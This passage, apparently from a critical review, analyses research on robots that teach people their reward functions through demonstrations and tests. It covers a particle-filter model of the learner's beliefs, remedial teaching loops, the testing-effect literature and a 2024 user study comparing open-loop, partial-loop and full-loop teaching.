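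The low-scoring group was taught by the counterfactual algorithm without feature scaffolding, which needs fewer demonstrations to reach the same final area. To keep the number of demonstrations equal across groups, the researchers had this algorithm pick demonstrations with 70 percent of the largest available gain in the delivery and skateboard domains. This made its lessons gentler than the published version's, but the group still did worst on easy tests.

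Lee later split the results by domain and found that the reversal between easy and hard tests was significant only in the skateboard domain. There, counterfactual selection raised scores on hard tests from 27% to 49% but lowered scores on easy tests from 77% to 59%. The learner has to consider both the distance to the skateboard and the remaining distance to the goal, so a mistake about the weights can change the whole route.

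### Did the curriculum move too fast?

In the 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues wondered whether the first few demonstrations had been too far from what people expected. Two years later, they described the results differently, saying participants had done better on concepts taught late and worse on those taught early, perhaps because the curriculum had hurried past the early ones without checking that participants understood them. This explanation became the main argument for putting tests between lessons. (At one point, Lee's dissertation mistakenly puts the gain on early concepts.)

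The 2022 study can't confirm this. The researchers sorted the tests by difficulty and did not record which demonstration had taught the concept behind each one. The easy tests may well have depended mostly on the early demonstrations, but that is an assumption. The study also had no comparison group with a slower curriculum. Participants took tests only after seeing all the demonstrations in a domain, so the data don't show when they stopped following the demonstrations.

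The group scores also fit the explanation poorly. People who had both kinds of scaffolding had no tests along the way either, yet they got 91% of the easy tests right. The trouble arose only when the algorithm could combine several features from the start. This suggests that the early demonstrations contained too much at once, as the researchers had first suspected. Breaking up the material might have been enough, even without tests.

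Lee suggests in his dissertation that if the people who did better on hard tests did worse on easy ones, they may have been copying the last demonstrations they saw, which looked most like the hard tests. Someone who had narrowed the weights enough to pass the hard tests should also pass the easy ones. Slower teaching wouldn't necessarily help people who copy. To tell this explanation from the others, a teacher would have to test each constraint soon after demonstrating it, and again in a layout that looks different.

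## How does the robot track what the learner believes?

A robot that tests people between lessons will sometimes get an answer that contradicts what it has just shown them. When Lee and colleagues tried this in 2024, 69 of the 70 people in the full-loop group missed at least one diagnostic test. The researchers' earlier learner model couldn't account for such answers because it represented the learner's belief as the region of weights that satisfies every constraint shown so far, and that region can only shrink.

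Suppose a learner has seen both mud demonstrations, so an ideal learner would know that a mud cell costs between two and four actions. The robot then gives a test in which avoiding a mud cell takes four extra actions, and the learner predicts the detour. This prediction implies that the learner believes mud costs at least four actions, or w_mud ≤ 4 w_action. But the second demonstration should have taught that mud costs at most four actions, or w_mud ≥ 4 w_action. Both constraints hold only if mud costs exactly four actions, and the weights that satisfy this form a line with no area on the sphere.

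A worse mistake leaves no weights that satisfy all the constraints. If the learner predicts a six-action detour, w_mud must be at most 6 w_action and at least 4 w_action, which is impossible when w_action is negative. The robot then has no estimate of the learner's beliefs to use in predicting what they expect.

In *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2023) abandoned exact IRL as a model of the learner, partly for this reason and partly because Huang and colleagues had found that people infer only approximately. Like Huang and colleagues, they keep a set of candidate beliefs and adjust the probability of each, but they also replace unlikely candidates as the lessons go on.

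### The particle filter

A particle filter approximates a probability distribution with a set of weighted samples, called particles. Here each particle is a vector of reward weights that the learner might believe is correct, and the particle's own weight is the probability that the learner holds that belief. This weight is called the particle's probability below, to distinguish it from the reward weights.

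The 2024 system works as follows:

1. Draw a set of beliefs from the starting distribution. In the delivery domain, these cover the half of the sphere on which actions lower the reward.
2. After each demonstration or test, derive one or more constraints and multiply the probability of every belief by its likelihood under each constraint.
3. Add up the resulting numbers. If the sum is below a threshold, the new evidence conflicts with almost everything in the set, so reset the filter.
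4. Divide each number by the sum, so that the probabilities add up to one.
5. Check whether a few beliefs now hold most of the probability. If so, draw a new set.

For a single constraint, the update rule is

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × L(x),

where L(x) is the likelihood of belief x.

The robot uses the same formula for demonstrations and tests, but they provide different kinds of evidence. After a demonstration, the robot can only predict what the learner will conclude, while a test answer shows something about what the learner did conclude. Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024), who extended the method to groups of learners in *Understanding Robot Minds*, compare this to the two stages of Bayesian estimation, in which a system predicts a hidden state and then corrects the prediction with a measurement. They also add a little random noise after each test, because the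 teacher may misread an answer.

### How much probability a belief loses

A constraint has the form w · d ≥ 0, where d is the difference in feature counts. Dividing d by its length gives the unit normal μ. For a belief x, the product μ · x is positive on the side of the sphere that satisfies the constraint, zero on the boundary and negative on the other side. Its absolute value increases with x's distance from the boundary, up to a maximum of one.

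Lee and colleagues wanted every belief on the consistent side to be equally likely, since each would favor the observed path over the alternative. On the other side, they wanted the likelihood to fall exponentially with distance. They therefore joined a uniform distribution to part of a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere:

v(x) = κ e^(κ μ·x) / (2π (e^κ − e^−κ)).

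The parameter κ controls how sharply the curve peaks.

The rule becomes much simpler once the two parts have to meet at the boundary. Let the likelihood be a constant A on the consistent side and B e^(κ μ·x) on the other. At the boundary μ · x is zero, so the exponential is one and B must equal A. Since step 4 divides by the sum, the shared constant cancels, which leaves

L(x) = 1 if μ · x ≥ 0,
L(x) = e^(κ μ·x) if μ · x < 0.

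The constants printed in the paper don't give this result. The paper sets the consistent part to 1/(2πc₁) and the other part to c₂ v(x)/c₁. The two parts meet only if c₂ = (e^κ − e^−κ)/κ, or about 3.63 when κ is 2. The paper defines c₂ as 1/(4π) divided by the value of a function f at the boundary. If f is the von Mises–Fisher density, c₂ is 1.81, exactly half the required value. If f is the combined density, as the notation suggests, c₂ can't exceed one, and the two parts still don't meet.

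The constant c₁ has a similar problem, because it is defined as a multiplier but the density divides by it. Both definitions would work if the uniform part were 1/(4π), the density over the whole sphere, and c₁ multiplied both parts. The printed formula probably mixes two versions of the same calculation. The text also describes the von Mises–Fisher part as centered on the inconsistent side, but the formula centers it on the consistent side, which is necessary for the likelihood to fall with distance.

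Lee repeats these equations in his dissertation. The software may well be correct, but if it followed the printed constants with f as the von Mises–Fisher density, a belief that barely violated a constraint would lose half its probability relative to one that barely satisfied it.

### An example with four beliefs

Suppose the learner might hold one of four beliefs, all equally likely at first. In each, the weight on recharging is 3.5 and the weight on an action is −1, but the mud weight is −3, −1, +1 or −6. The true mud weight is −3. For illustration, let κ be 5.

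The robot first takes two extra actions to avoid a mud cell. The difference in feature counts is (−1, 0, 2), with length √5. For a learner who puts the mud weight at −1, the belief vector has length √14.25, or about 3.77, so

μ · x = (1 − 2) / (√5 × 3.77) ≈ −0.118,

and the likelihood is e^(−0.59) ≈ 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.17 for someone who thinks mud is good. The beliefs −3 and −6 both satisfy the constraint, so their likelihood is one.

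The robot then gives a test in which avoiding the mud takes four extra actions. The robot would go straight through, but the learner predicts the detour. The difference between the learner's path and the correct one gives the constraint (−1, 0, 4). This constraint describes what the learner seems to believe, so the robot's true weights violate it.

| Mud weight | Start | Likelihood of the demonstration | Probability after it | Likelihood of the wrong answer | Probability after it |
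|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (true) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| +1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| −6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.50 |

After the demonstration, the true weights are tied as the most probable belief. After the wrong answer, the most probable belief is −6, which corresponds to a learner who knows mud is bad but thinks it is twice as bad as it is. The true weights also become slightly more probable, but only because the two milder beliefs lose so much probability. The robot already knows its reward and uses the filter only to estimate what the learner believes, so the filter is right to move away from the robot's own weights.

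Lee, Simmons and Admoni set κ to 2 in the user study because that value seemed to work well in practice (*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency (Supplementary Material)*). With this value, the final probabilities in the example would be 0.33, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.37, in the order of the table. A single constraint can reduce a belief's probability by at most 86 percent relative to the beliefs that satisfy it, and most beliefs lose far less. The demonstration in which the robot crosses mud to save four actions is meant to rule out a mud weight of −6, but it makes that belief only 13 percent less probable relative to the true one. The filter therefore responds slowly to the fine distinctions that the later demonstrations teach.

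### When a demonstration and an answer cancel out

The example left out the robot's second demonstration, which normally comes before the test. It gives the constraint (1, 0, −4), the exact opposite of the one from the learner's wrong answer. Every belief violates one of these two constraints, unless it lies exactly on the boundary, so the combined likelihood is

L(x) = e^(−κ |μ·x|).

The particle filter gives the most weight to beliefs on the boundary and less to those farther away on either side. It keeps all of them, whereas exact IRL would keep only those on the boundary.

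That prevents the collapse, but it can give a strange estimate of the learner. With the second demonstration included and κ back at 5, the final probabilities are 0.45 for −3, 0.12 for −1, 0.02 for +1 and 0.41 for −6. The robot has seen the learner overestimate the penalty for mud, yet the true weights get the highest probability because they lie slightly closer to the boundary. The formula counts the robot's expectation that the learner would understand the demonstration as strongly as the learner's own answer, which arguably should count for more.

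The formula also treats every wrong answer as a sign of mistaken beliefs about the reward weights and doesn't allow for bad planning. If a learner knows the weights perfectly but traces a path with two needless actions, the comparison with the correct path gives (0, 0, 2), which implies that the learner thinks actions raise the reward. Every belief in the starting set violates this, and probability moves toward beliefs in which actions lower the reward very little.

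### Resampling

After many updates, a handful of beliefs can end up with nearly all the probability. The others then take up computing time without adding information, and the filter describes the important part of the distribution with too few points. To detect this, the robot calculates the effective sample size:

n_eff = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²).

The effective sample size is 4 when four beliefs are equally probable. In the table, it falls to about 3.2 after the demonstration and 2.5 after the wrong answer.

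When the number drops below a threshold, the robot draws a new set of beliefs from the old one in proportion to their probabilities, so a probable belief may appear several times and an improbable one may disappear. It uses systematic resampling, which takes evenly spaced picks along the accumulated probabilities. A belief with a quarter of the total probability therefore gets about a quarter of the picks.

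The robot also adjusts the number of particles, using more when the learner could believe almost anything and fewer when the range of likely beliefs is narrow. A procedure called KLD-resampling chooses the number so that the estimate stays within a set limit of the true distribution, according to a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

If the robot draws new sets too often, the particles become copies of a few beliefs, and none are left to match the learner if they turn out to think something different. Lee and colleagues therefore resample only when the effective sample size is low, and add a little Gaussian noise to the new particles to spread the copies out.

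### Resetting after a surprising answer

Even with the noise, the particles may all be in one part of the sphere when the learner gives an answer that suggests a belief in another part. Reweighting can't help much then, because every particle fits the answer poorly. Roboticists know a version of this as the kidnapped robot problem, in which someone moves a robot to another place after it has worked out its position. Lee and colleagues borrowed a solution from robotics.

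The robot checks the sum in step 3 before dividing by it. Suppose κ is 2 and all the particles are very close to the true weights. If the learner predicts the four-action detour, the sum is still about 90 percent of its value for an answer that fits. But if the learner steers the robot away from the station when it could recharge on a route of the same length, the sum falls to about 23 percent. The learner seems to think that recharging is bad, and no particle represents that belief.

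In a reset, the robot draws new particles from the distribution for the constraint it has just received and adds them to the existing ones. To decide how many to draw, it spreads particles evenly over the side that fits the answer and applies the KLD calculation to them. With κ at 2, about 70 percent of the new particles land on the side that fits, and the rest on the other side, mostly near the boundary. The old particles remain, so one odd answer doesn't erase everything the robot had inferred.

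The published pseudocode mistakenly carries the undivided probabilities forward from one update to the next, so their sum would keep shrinking even if the learner made no errors, and would eventually trigger a needless reset. The software presumably carries forward the probabilities from step 4 instead.

### From beliefs to expected paths

The robot uses the filter to predict which path the learner would expect in a new layout. It would take too long to plan a path for every particle, and neighboring particles usually lead to the same path anyway. Lee and colleagues therefore sample 25 beliefs that are spread out:

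1. Resample a copy of the particles to get a set of candidates in which probable beliefs are more common.
2. Pick one candidate.
3. Add the candidate that is furthest from all those already picked, and repeat until there are 25.

This greedy procedure approximately solves the k-center problem, which is to choose k points so that no candidate is far from its nearest chosen point. The largest remaining distance is at most twice the smallest achievable.

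The robot then predicts a path for each sampled belief, as in the 2022 algorithm, but the beliefs now reflect the person's answers. If most of the probability is on −6, many of the sampled learners will expect long detours around mud, so a layout where the robot walks straight through it will contradict their expectations.

However, spreading the samples out can lead the robot to give as much attention to a path that hardly anyone would expect as to the most likely one. In the four-belief example, +1 has a probability of only 2 percent, but it is the belief furthest from −6. If the procedure picks −6 first and a copy of +1 remains after step 1, it will pick +1 next.

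When planning, the robot replaces each particle, or sampled belief, with the closest of the 2,500 beliefs that Lee had solved in advance. These are spread over the whole sphere and are close enough together for the early lessons. But the full delivery curriculum narrows an ideal learner's belief to 0.21 percent of the sphere, which would contain only about five of the 2,500.

The filter guides only part of the teaching. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues explain that they choose the first demonstrations of each lesson with the idealized model of an exact IRL learner. When the learner departs from that model, they use the filter to help select remedial demonstrations and tests. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* later sampled from the filter to build its fixed curriculum, without adapting it to anyone's answers.

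### What does a correct answer change?

The published descriptions disagree on how test answers update the filter. According to the 2024 paper, each wrong answer produces one constraint, which comes from comparing the learner's path with the correct path. A correct answer can't produce a constraint this way because the two paths are the same or equally good, so the filter would stay as it was before the test.

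In the supplement, Lee and colleagues write that any test response produces one or more constraints. For example, a response that takes a two-action detour around mud implies that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two actions. This method treats the learner's path like a demonstration and compares it with other paths the learner could have predicted. Jayaraman and colleagues also update the model after correct answers. In their illustration, a correct answer shifts probability toward beliefs that satisfy the constraints, and the robot's confirmation shifts it further. A wrong answer shifts probability away from those beliefs, and the robot's correction partly reverses the shift.

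The difference matters for a learner who is doing well. In the example with four beliefs and κ at 5, −6 and the true weights each have a probability of 0.37 after the first demonstration. The learner then correctly predicts that the robot will go straight through the mud. If correct answers count, the probability of −6 drops to 0.29 and that of the true weights rises to 0.41. If they don't, both stay at 0.37, and the robot is no more confident in this learner than in someone who has never taken the test. It would still move on to the next lesson, because that depends only on whether the answer was correct, but it would have a poorer idea of what the learner expects if remedial teaching became necessary later.

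Counting correct answers seems the better choice, especially when κ is 2. If the robot starts with no idea what the learner believes, a demonstration leaves about 30 percent of the probability on the wrong side of the demonstration's constraint. A correct answer is good evidence against much of that 30 percent.

### More than three features

The likelihood works for any number of features, since it depends only on μ · x. The printed constants are for three features, but they cancel when the robot normalizes the probabilities. The choice of κ, however, depends on the number of features. Averaged over all possible beliefs, the size of μ · x is 0.5 with three features and about 0.26 with ten. With κ at 2, a belief at the average distance on the wrong side keeps 37 percent of its probability with three features and 60 percent with ten. The same demonstration would change the filter much less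 with ten features, so someone would have to tune κ again.

Computing behavior in advance gets harder much more quickly as features are added. With three features, the robot uses 2,500 precomputed beliefs. To space them as closely, it would need about 55,000 with four features and more than 500 billion with ten. An efficient planner could instead work out paths only for the beliefs it samples, though the number of possible layouts would remain a problem. Lee and colleagues tested the filter with people only in domains with three features.

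### Has anyone checked the filter against real learners?

To check the filter, the robot could estimate the learner's chance of passing each test beforehand by adding up the probabilities of all the beliefs that lead to the correct path. If the filter is accurate, people should pass about 70 percent of the tests for which this estimate is 70 percent. The filter should also be better than a simple guess at predicting which wrong path someone will choose.

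Neither the 2024 paper nor Lee's dissertation reports such a comparison. The user study compared ways of teaching, but no group had the full loop without the particle filter. A simpler system could show a remedial demonstration for whatever constraint the learner had just missed, without estimating the learner's belief. Any benefit of the full loop could therefore come mostly from the tests and extra practice rather than the filter. Lee and colleagues released the study data, so other researchers could check the predictions.

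Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues (2024) come closest to checking such learner models in *Modeling human learning of demonstration-based explanations for user-centric explainable AI*. They note that researchers have rarely validated these models with data from real users. They turn the teacher's filter into a simulated learner by adding an understanding factor, the share of probability that an update puts on the consistent side of a constraint. With a factor of one, the learner rules out everything on the other side. The factor rises after feedback and returns to its starting value when a new concept begins.

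The researchers simulated four participants from the closed-loop study, two who had seen only demonstrations and two who had also taken tests. They adjusted the starting factor by hand, to values between 0.75 and 0.95. For the people who had received feedback, they also adjusted how much the factor rose after right and wrong answers. They tuned these values until the simulated learner's final knowledge was close to the participant's score on the last six tests.

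They conclude that the model closely matches how real learners performed. But with up to three adjustable numbers to match one score per person, a close fit was almost certain. The model's measure of knowledge also differs from a test score. It is the total probability of beliefs that would reproduce the robot's behavior throughout the domain, and a person can pass an easy test while holding a belief far from any of these. A stronger check would fit the factor to someone's answers during the lessons and then predict their results on the final tests.

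In the group study, Jayaraman and colleagues simulated learners with particle filters of the same design as the teacher's, except that the learners learned from demonstrations and feedback but not from taking a test. We can use such results to study how the teaching behaves if people learn this way, but not to test whether they do.

The 2024 study collected one piece of evidence about participants' beliefs by asking them to guess the reward weights after the final tests in each domain. Lee checked only the signs of the guesses, apparently counting a participant as correct if every sign was right. In the full-loop group, 28 of 68 people were wrong in the delivery domain and 31 of 68 in the skateboard domain. Random guessing would do much worse, getting all three signs right only one time in eight. Still, everyone in this group had received remedial teaching wherever they missed a test, and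 an ideal learner would know the signs long before the end of the curriculum.

Some learners may have understood the robot's behavior but had trouble expressing it in numbers. Lee takes the result as further evidence that people probably don't carry out IRL the way the model assumes. If a learner copies remembered paths, no set of reward weights describes their beliefs. The filter would still find weights that fit the answers, and the robot would choose its remedial demonstrations based on those weights.

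## What happens when the learner gets a test wrong?

The particle filter estimates what the learner believes, but a simpler rule decides when the robot moves on. In the full loop that Lee and colleagues tried out in 2024, the robot goes through these steps:

1. Take the next lesson, a batch of related knowledge components such as the lower and upper limits on the cost of mud.
2. Show demonstrations for the lesson, each adding one new component where possible.
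3. Give diagnostic tests on the lesson's components. If the learner passes them all, go back to step 1.
4. After a wrong answer, show the correct path next to the learner's and compare the two to find the missed component.
5. Give a remedial demonstration of that component, then a remedial test.
6. If the learner fails the remedial test, show the correct path again and give another test without a new demonstration. Repeat until the learner passes, then go back to step 1.

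*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* uses the partial loop, which ends each lesson with the feedback in step 4. If the learner answers correctly, the robot says only that the answer was right.

### The mud lesson, branch by branch

Suppose the robot has shown both mud demonstrations: the two-action detour and the direct path that saves four actions. It then gives one diagnostic test for each limit.

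If the learner correctly predicts the short detour in one test and the direct path in the other, the robot skips remedial teaching and moves on to the recharging lesson. One person in the full-loop group passed the tests in every lesson and so never received remedial teaching. Lee and colleagues left that person out of the analysis because that person's results couldn't show whether remedial teaching works.

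If the learner predicts the four-action detour, the robot shows the direct path beside it. The robot then gives a remedial demonstration in a plainer layout, again crossing mud to save four actions. A remedial test with the same trade-off follows. In the published example, the learner passes this test and the lesson ends.

If the learner predicts the detour again, the robot shows the correct path and tests them on another layout. This repeats until the learner predicts that the robot will go through the mud. The demonstrations then resume with the lesson on recharging.

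The learner still sees the robot's behavior during the tests-only stage, because the feedback includes the optimal path. But the robot chose the layout to be challenging, and the learner has to predict the path before seeing it.

### Finding the missed component

To find the missed component, the robot subtracts the feature counts of the learner's path from those of the correct path. In the test above, the difference in mud, recharges and actions is (1, 0, −4), just as in the second mud demonstration, so the missed component is "mud costs at most four actions". The robot's own weights always satisfy a constraint found this way, since the correct path earns more than the wrong one. (The particle filter uses the reverse inequality.)

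In this example the missed component belongs to the current lesson, but a learner can also miss one from an earlier lesson. Suppose the robot is testing the last component of the delivery curriculum, that a recharge adds at least as much reward as a mud cell takes away. The correct path crosses one mud cell to reach the station and is no longer than the mud-free route that bypasses it, so its counts of mud cells, recharges and actions are (1, 1, n). A learner who ignores the station has missed the intended component. Another learner might go to the station but take four extra actions to avoid the mud, with counts (0, 1, n + 4). The recharges cancel, and the difference is again (1, 0, −4). This learner values recharging highly enough but overestimates the penalty for mud, so the robot returns to a component from the first lesson.

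A wrong answer can also reveal that the learner missed a component the curriculum never demonstrated. Suppose the only way to the station crosses a mud cell and adds two actions, so the robot skips the station. The correct path then has no mud cells, no recharges and n actions. If the learner predicts a trip to the station, their path has one mud cell, one recharge and n + 2 actions. They have missed that the reward for a recharge is no greater than the combined penalty for a mud cell and two actions. The curriculum leaves this component out because the earlier limits already imply it, but a person who hasn't combined those limits may need to see it demonstrated.

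A learner can miss different components on different tests. In the 2024 paper, the learner must pass a test for every component they missed before the next lesson begins, but the pseudocode in Lee's dissertation ends the remedial teaching after a single correct answer. Under the pseudocode, a learner who first made a mistake about mud and then one about recharging could move on after passing only a test about recharging.

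### Plain demonstrations, cluttered tests

Several layouts can usually convey the same component. For remedial demonstrations, the robot uses the particle filter to find layouts where the learner probably expects a different path, and it prefers those with little visual clutter. For example, a single mud cell on the direct route, with nothing else on the grid, makes the trade-off easy to spot.

When choosing tests, the robot reverses the visual criteria and looks for layouts that don't resemble the demonstrations and that contain distracting objects. A learner who remembers the robot walking straight ahead could pass a lookalike test by copying that path. But if the package is in another corner and there are three irrelevant mud patches, the learner has to work out which patch matters. This is important if, as Lee suspects, some people copy demonstrations without inferring any reward.

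The evidence for plain demonstrations comes mainly from the skateboard domain in the group's 2021 study. Nobody has compared plain and cluttered tests within the loop. Clutter makes planning harder, so more of the learner's wrong answers will probably come from overlooking a route. The robot will treat those answers as mistakes about the reward.

### Why test again instead of showing more?

Lee and colleagues justify the tests-only stage with the testing effect, the finding that taking a test on something can improve later memory of it more than studying it again. In a well-known demonstration, *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 students a short passage about the sun or sea otters and divided the session into four periods. One group read the passage in all four. Another read it in three, then wrote down everything they could remember in the fourth. The last group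 read it in one period and took this recall test in the other three, without feedback.

| Learning session | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Four reading periods | 83% | 40% |
| Three reading periods, one test | 78% | 56% |
| One reading period, three tests | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read went through the passage about 14 times and were the most confident that they would remember it. Those who took three tests read it 3.4 times. The test periods were twice as long as the reading periods, which could have helped the tested groups. But in the paper's other experiment, where both periods lasted seven minutes, students who had taken a test still remembered more after a week than those who had only read, by 56% to 42%.

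These results give only limited support to the robot's rule. After five minutes, the students who had taken the most tests remembered the least, and the robot's learners in the 2024 study took their final tests right after the teaching. After a week, both groups that had taken tests clearly did better than the group that hadn't, but the difference between one test and three could be due to chance (p ≈ .23, from the reported t statistic). So the experiment supports including tests, but gives weaker support for replacing further study with them.

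In *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention*, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) had students learn word lists. Students recalled the most a week later when they had alternated between study and test trials. The robot's tests-only stage arguably alternates too, if the correct path in the feedback counts as study. If it doesn't, the finding is a reason for the robot to keep giving demonstrations.

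In a poster for the 2023 version of the loop, Lee and colleagues also list expertise reversal among their principles. Expertise reversal means that guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who know more. It could justify skipping remedial teaching for someone who passes, but it's a strange reason to stop giving demonstrations to someone who has just failed twice.

Tests can also help indirectly. The review that Lee and colleagues cite for the testing effect, also by Roediger and Karpicke (2006), distinguishes direct effects of testing from mediated ones. Direct effects come from retrieving something from memory, while mediated effects come from what the test leads to, such as more study. When the robot chooses a remedial demonstration based on a wrong answer, any benefit of that demonstration is mediated. The demonstration could therefore help even if predicting a path taught the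 learner nothing.

### From remembering a text to inferring a reward

A student recalling a passage about sea otters has to reproduce what it said, while a person learning the robot's reward has to infer a rule from examples and apply it in layouts they have never seen. *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer* (2016) reports that most research on the testing effect uses the same material in the practice test and the final test.

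*Effects of testing on learning of functions* (Kang, McDaniel and Pashler, 2011) reports an experiment closer to the robot's task. Fifty students had to discover how much of one fictional element a Martian organism releases when it absorbs a given amount of another. The relationship was V-shaped, so the amount released fell as the amount absorbed rose to 50, then climbed again. Both amounts appeared as bars without numbers. Half the students watched 200 pairs of bars for six seconds each. The others saw the first bar, set the second to their best guess and then saw the correct height, all within six seconds.

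After a 20-minute video, everyone estimated the output for 100 inputs, about half of which had not appeared in training. The students who had guessed first had a mean squared error of 308, compared with 522 for those who had only watched. They also did better on the new inputs, and their advantage appeared the same day, unlike the advantage for prose. This supports having people predict the robot's path before they see it.

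But guessing didn't clearly make people better at extending a pattern they had already found. Among the students who had learned the falling side of the V, 9 of 22 guessers and 6 of 15 watchers extended it to new inputs. Guessing seems to have mainly helped more students find the pattern. The guessers also had 200 attempts at a relationship between two quantities, while the robot's learner gets a few tests on a trade-off and has to plan a route as well.

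In *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, Pan and Rickard (2018) combined 192 results from 122 experiments and found that testing improved performance on new questions or in new contexts by 0.40 standard deviations. The benefit was among the weakest for problems involving worked examples, which robot demonstrations closely resemble. It also depended strongly on how well people did on the practice tests. If success on those tests produces the benefit, a learner who keeps failing will gain the least from being tested. After corrections for publication bias, the estimates often showed no benefit unless conditions were favorable.

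The delay may matter for transfer too. *Interaction of repetition and retention interval influences the transfer effect* (2025) found that repeated study and testing, with feedback on the answers, had an advantage over restudy that grew for trained items during the following week but shrank for untrained ones. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (2023), a review of research on testing, concludes that the benefits do reach closely related material, and a new delivery layout is closely related to the ones in the lessons. Still, the robot's designers are relying on an effect that researchers have established much better for memory than for this kind of inference.

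### Feedback straight after the mistake

The robot corrects each wrong answer before doing anything else. Lee and colleagues cite a 2013 article by Kenneth Koedinger, Julie Booth and David Klahr for the claim that immediate feedback on errors improves learning. Immediate correction also makes sense here because later lessons build on earlier ones. A learner who leaves the mud lesson wrongly thinking that the penalty for crossing mud equals the penalty for six actions may misread a later demonstration in which the robot crosses mud to recharge.

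Showing the two paths side by side also lets the learner compare the robot's path with a path they expected, since they have just drawn it. A demonstration can't guarantee this comparison, because the robot has to guess which alternative the learner has in mind. However, the feedback shows only that the learner's path was worse, so the learner still has to work out why. In the mud test, they would have to notice that the detour added four actions to avoid one mud cell, and conclude that it wasn't worth it.

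Kang and colleagues gave students the correct answer within seconds, and Roediger and Karpicke didn't give it at all. Neither experiment, nor the 2024 robot study, compared immediate with delayed feedback.

### One wrong path, several explanations

The comparison always produces a single missed component, and the robot gives the same diagnosis to learners whose different beliefs lead them to the same path. For example, reaching the station described earlier means crossing one mud cell and taking two extra actions. A learner who puts the penalty for mud at 3 but the value of a recharge at 6 will make the trip, with a gain of 6 − 3 − 2 = 1. A learner who correctly values a recharge at 3.5 but puts the penalty for mud at only 1 will also make it, with a gain of 3.5 − 1 − 2 = 0.5.

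The remedial demonstration, in which the robot ignores the station, won't necessarily correct the right belief. The learner who underestimates mud could explain the demonstration by lowering the value of a recharge to 2.5. The trip would then lose 0.5, so the learner would pass the remedial test with two wrong weights instead of one. The filter might have used earlier answers to infer which mistake was more likely, but the robot takes the missed component from the two paths and uses the filter only to choose a layout for it.

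Bad planning can distort this diagnosis, just as it distorts the particle filter's estimate. A learner who knows the penalty for mud but overlooks a two-action detour in a cluttered layout will send the robot straight through, as would someone who thinks mud has no penalty. The robot will then demonstrate a limit that the learner already knows. One unnecessary demonstration does little harm, but a learner who plans poorly can fail repeatedly, and more examples of the trade-off won't help them find routes.

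The robot could check whether a wrong answer came from difficulty with planning by drawing two routes and asking the learner which one the robot would take. This would remove most of the planning while still testing the trade-off. If the learner chose correctly but failed when drawing a path, the problem would more likely be planning than understanding the reward. The answer would be easier to guess, so this question would work better as a follow-up to the drawing task than as a replacement.

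### Passing at last

Neither the paper nor the pseudocode sets a maximum number of remedial tests. One participant in the full-loop group had more interactions than three standard deviations above the group's mean. Lee and colleagues took the repeated failures on similar tests as a sign of inattention and excluded this person as an outlier. They may have been right, but an attentive learner who needed another kind of help would have left the same record. The loop can't distinguish between these cases or try a different kind of help.

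A single correct answer is also weak evidence that the learner has understood. Someone who can see both routes but picks between them at random has a 50 percent chance of passing each test and an 88 percent chance of passing at least one of the first three, so almost any guesser will eventually pass under this rule.

Even a learner who isn't guessing can pass for the wrong reason. A learner who predicts a detour, then sees the robot cross mud in both the feedback and the remedial demonstration, may conclude that the robot doesn't mind mud at all. They will then correctly predict the direct path in the remedial test, and the robot will move on to recharging, although the learner has lost the lower limit that the first demonstration taught. To catch this, the robot would have to test both limits again before leaving the lesson. For a learner who never passes, the robot could cap the number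 of tests and then give a plain demonstration or a direct explanation.

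## Does the closed loop help people predict the robot in new situations?

Lee and colleagues (2024) recruited 206 people on Prolific to test whether the closed loop teaches better than demonstrations alone. They excluded two and analyzed the other 204, with 68 in each of three groups. The open-loop group saw only demonstrations, the partial-loop group also had tests and feedback, and the full-loop group had remedial teaching as well.

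The open loop was a fairly strong baseline because it used the group's 2022 counterfactual scaffolding at a slower pace, introducing one new knowledge component at a time.

People in the full loop needed different amounts of remedial teaching, so the researchers ran that group first and counted each demonstration or test as one interaction. The median was 11 interactions in the delivery domain and 22 in the skateboard domain, and the researchers gave the other two groups the same number in each domain.

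Every participant learned both domains, and the researchers balanced the order. After being taught each domain, participants traced the robot's path in six new layouts (two easy, two medium and two hard). The main measure was regret, the reward lost by following the participant's path instead of the best one.

### The skateboard domain

The skateboard domain has three reward features, like the delivery domain, but the choices are harder to work out. Every action costs 1 point. The robot earns back 0.825 on each move it makes with a skateboard and 0.4875 on each move along a marked path. A move therefore costs 0.175 points on the skateboard and 0.5125 on the path. (Presumably the robot can't collect both bonuses at once, or it could gain points by riding back and forth forever.)

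Suppose the goal is five moves away, the skateboard is three moves away, and picking it up takes one action. If the goal is four moves from the skateboard, the robot would lose 3 + 1 + 4 × 0.175 = 4.7 points by fetching the skateboard and 5 points by walking straight to the goal, so it fetches the skateboard. If the goal is six moves from the skateboard, it would lose 5.05 points by fetching it, so it walks straight to the goal instead. To predict this, the learner has to add up both legs of the trip before choosing the first move.

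### What happened to regret

The full loop had the lowest mean regret, as this table of the three groups shows.

| Domain | Open loop | Partial loop | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Skateboard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The difference between the full and open loops was significant (p = .027) and is the basis for the paper's headline figure, a 43 percent reduction in regret. With the less rounded means in Lee's dissertation, the reduction is closer to 41 percent. The partial loop did not differ significantly from either.

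Most of the gain came from the skateboard domain, where the full loop again had significantly lower regret than the open loop (p = .014). In the delivery domain, the full loop's advantage was small, and the researchers report no significant difference between the groups. The partial and full loops had almost identical regret there, so remedial teaching seems to have brought no benefit beyond the tests and feedback.

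The full loop helped on average, but people varied a great deal within each group. Going by the published F value of 3.65, the type of loop accounts for only about 3.5 percent of the variation in regret between participants, so it is a poor predictor of how well any one person did.

### Fewer mistakes, or smaller ones?

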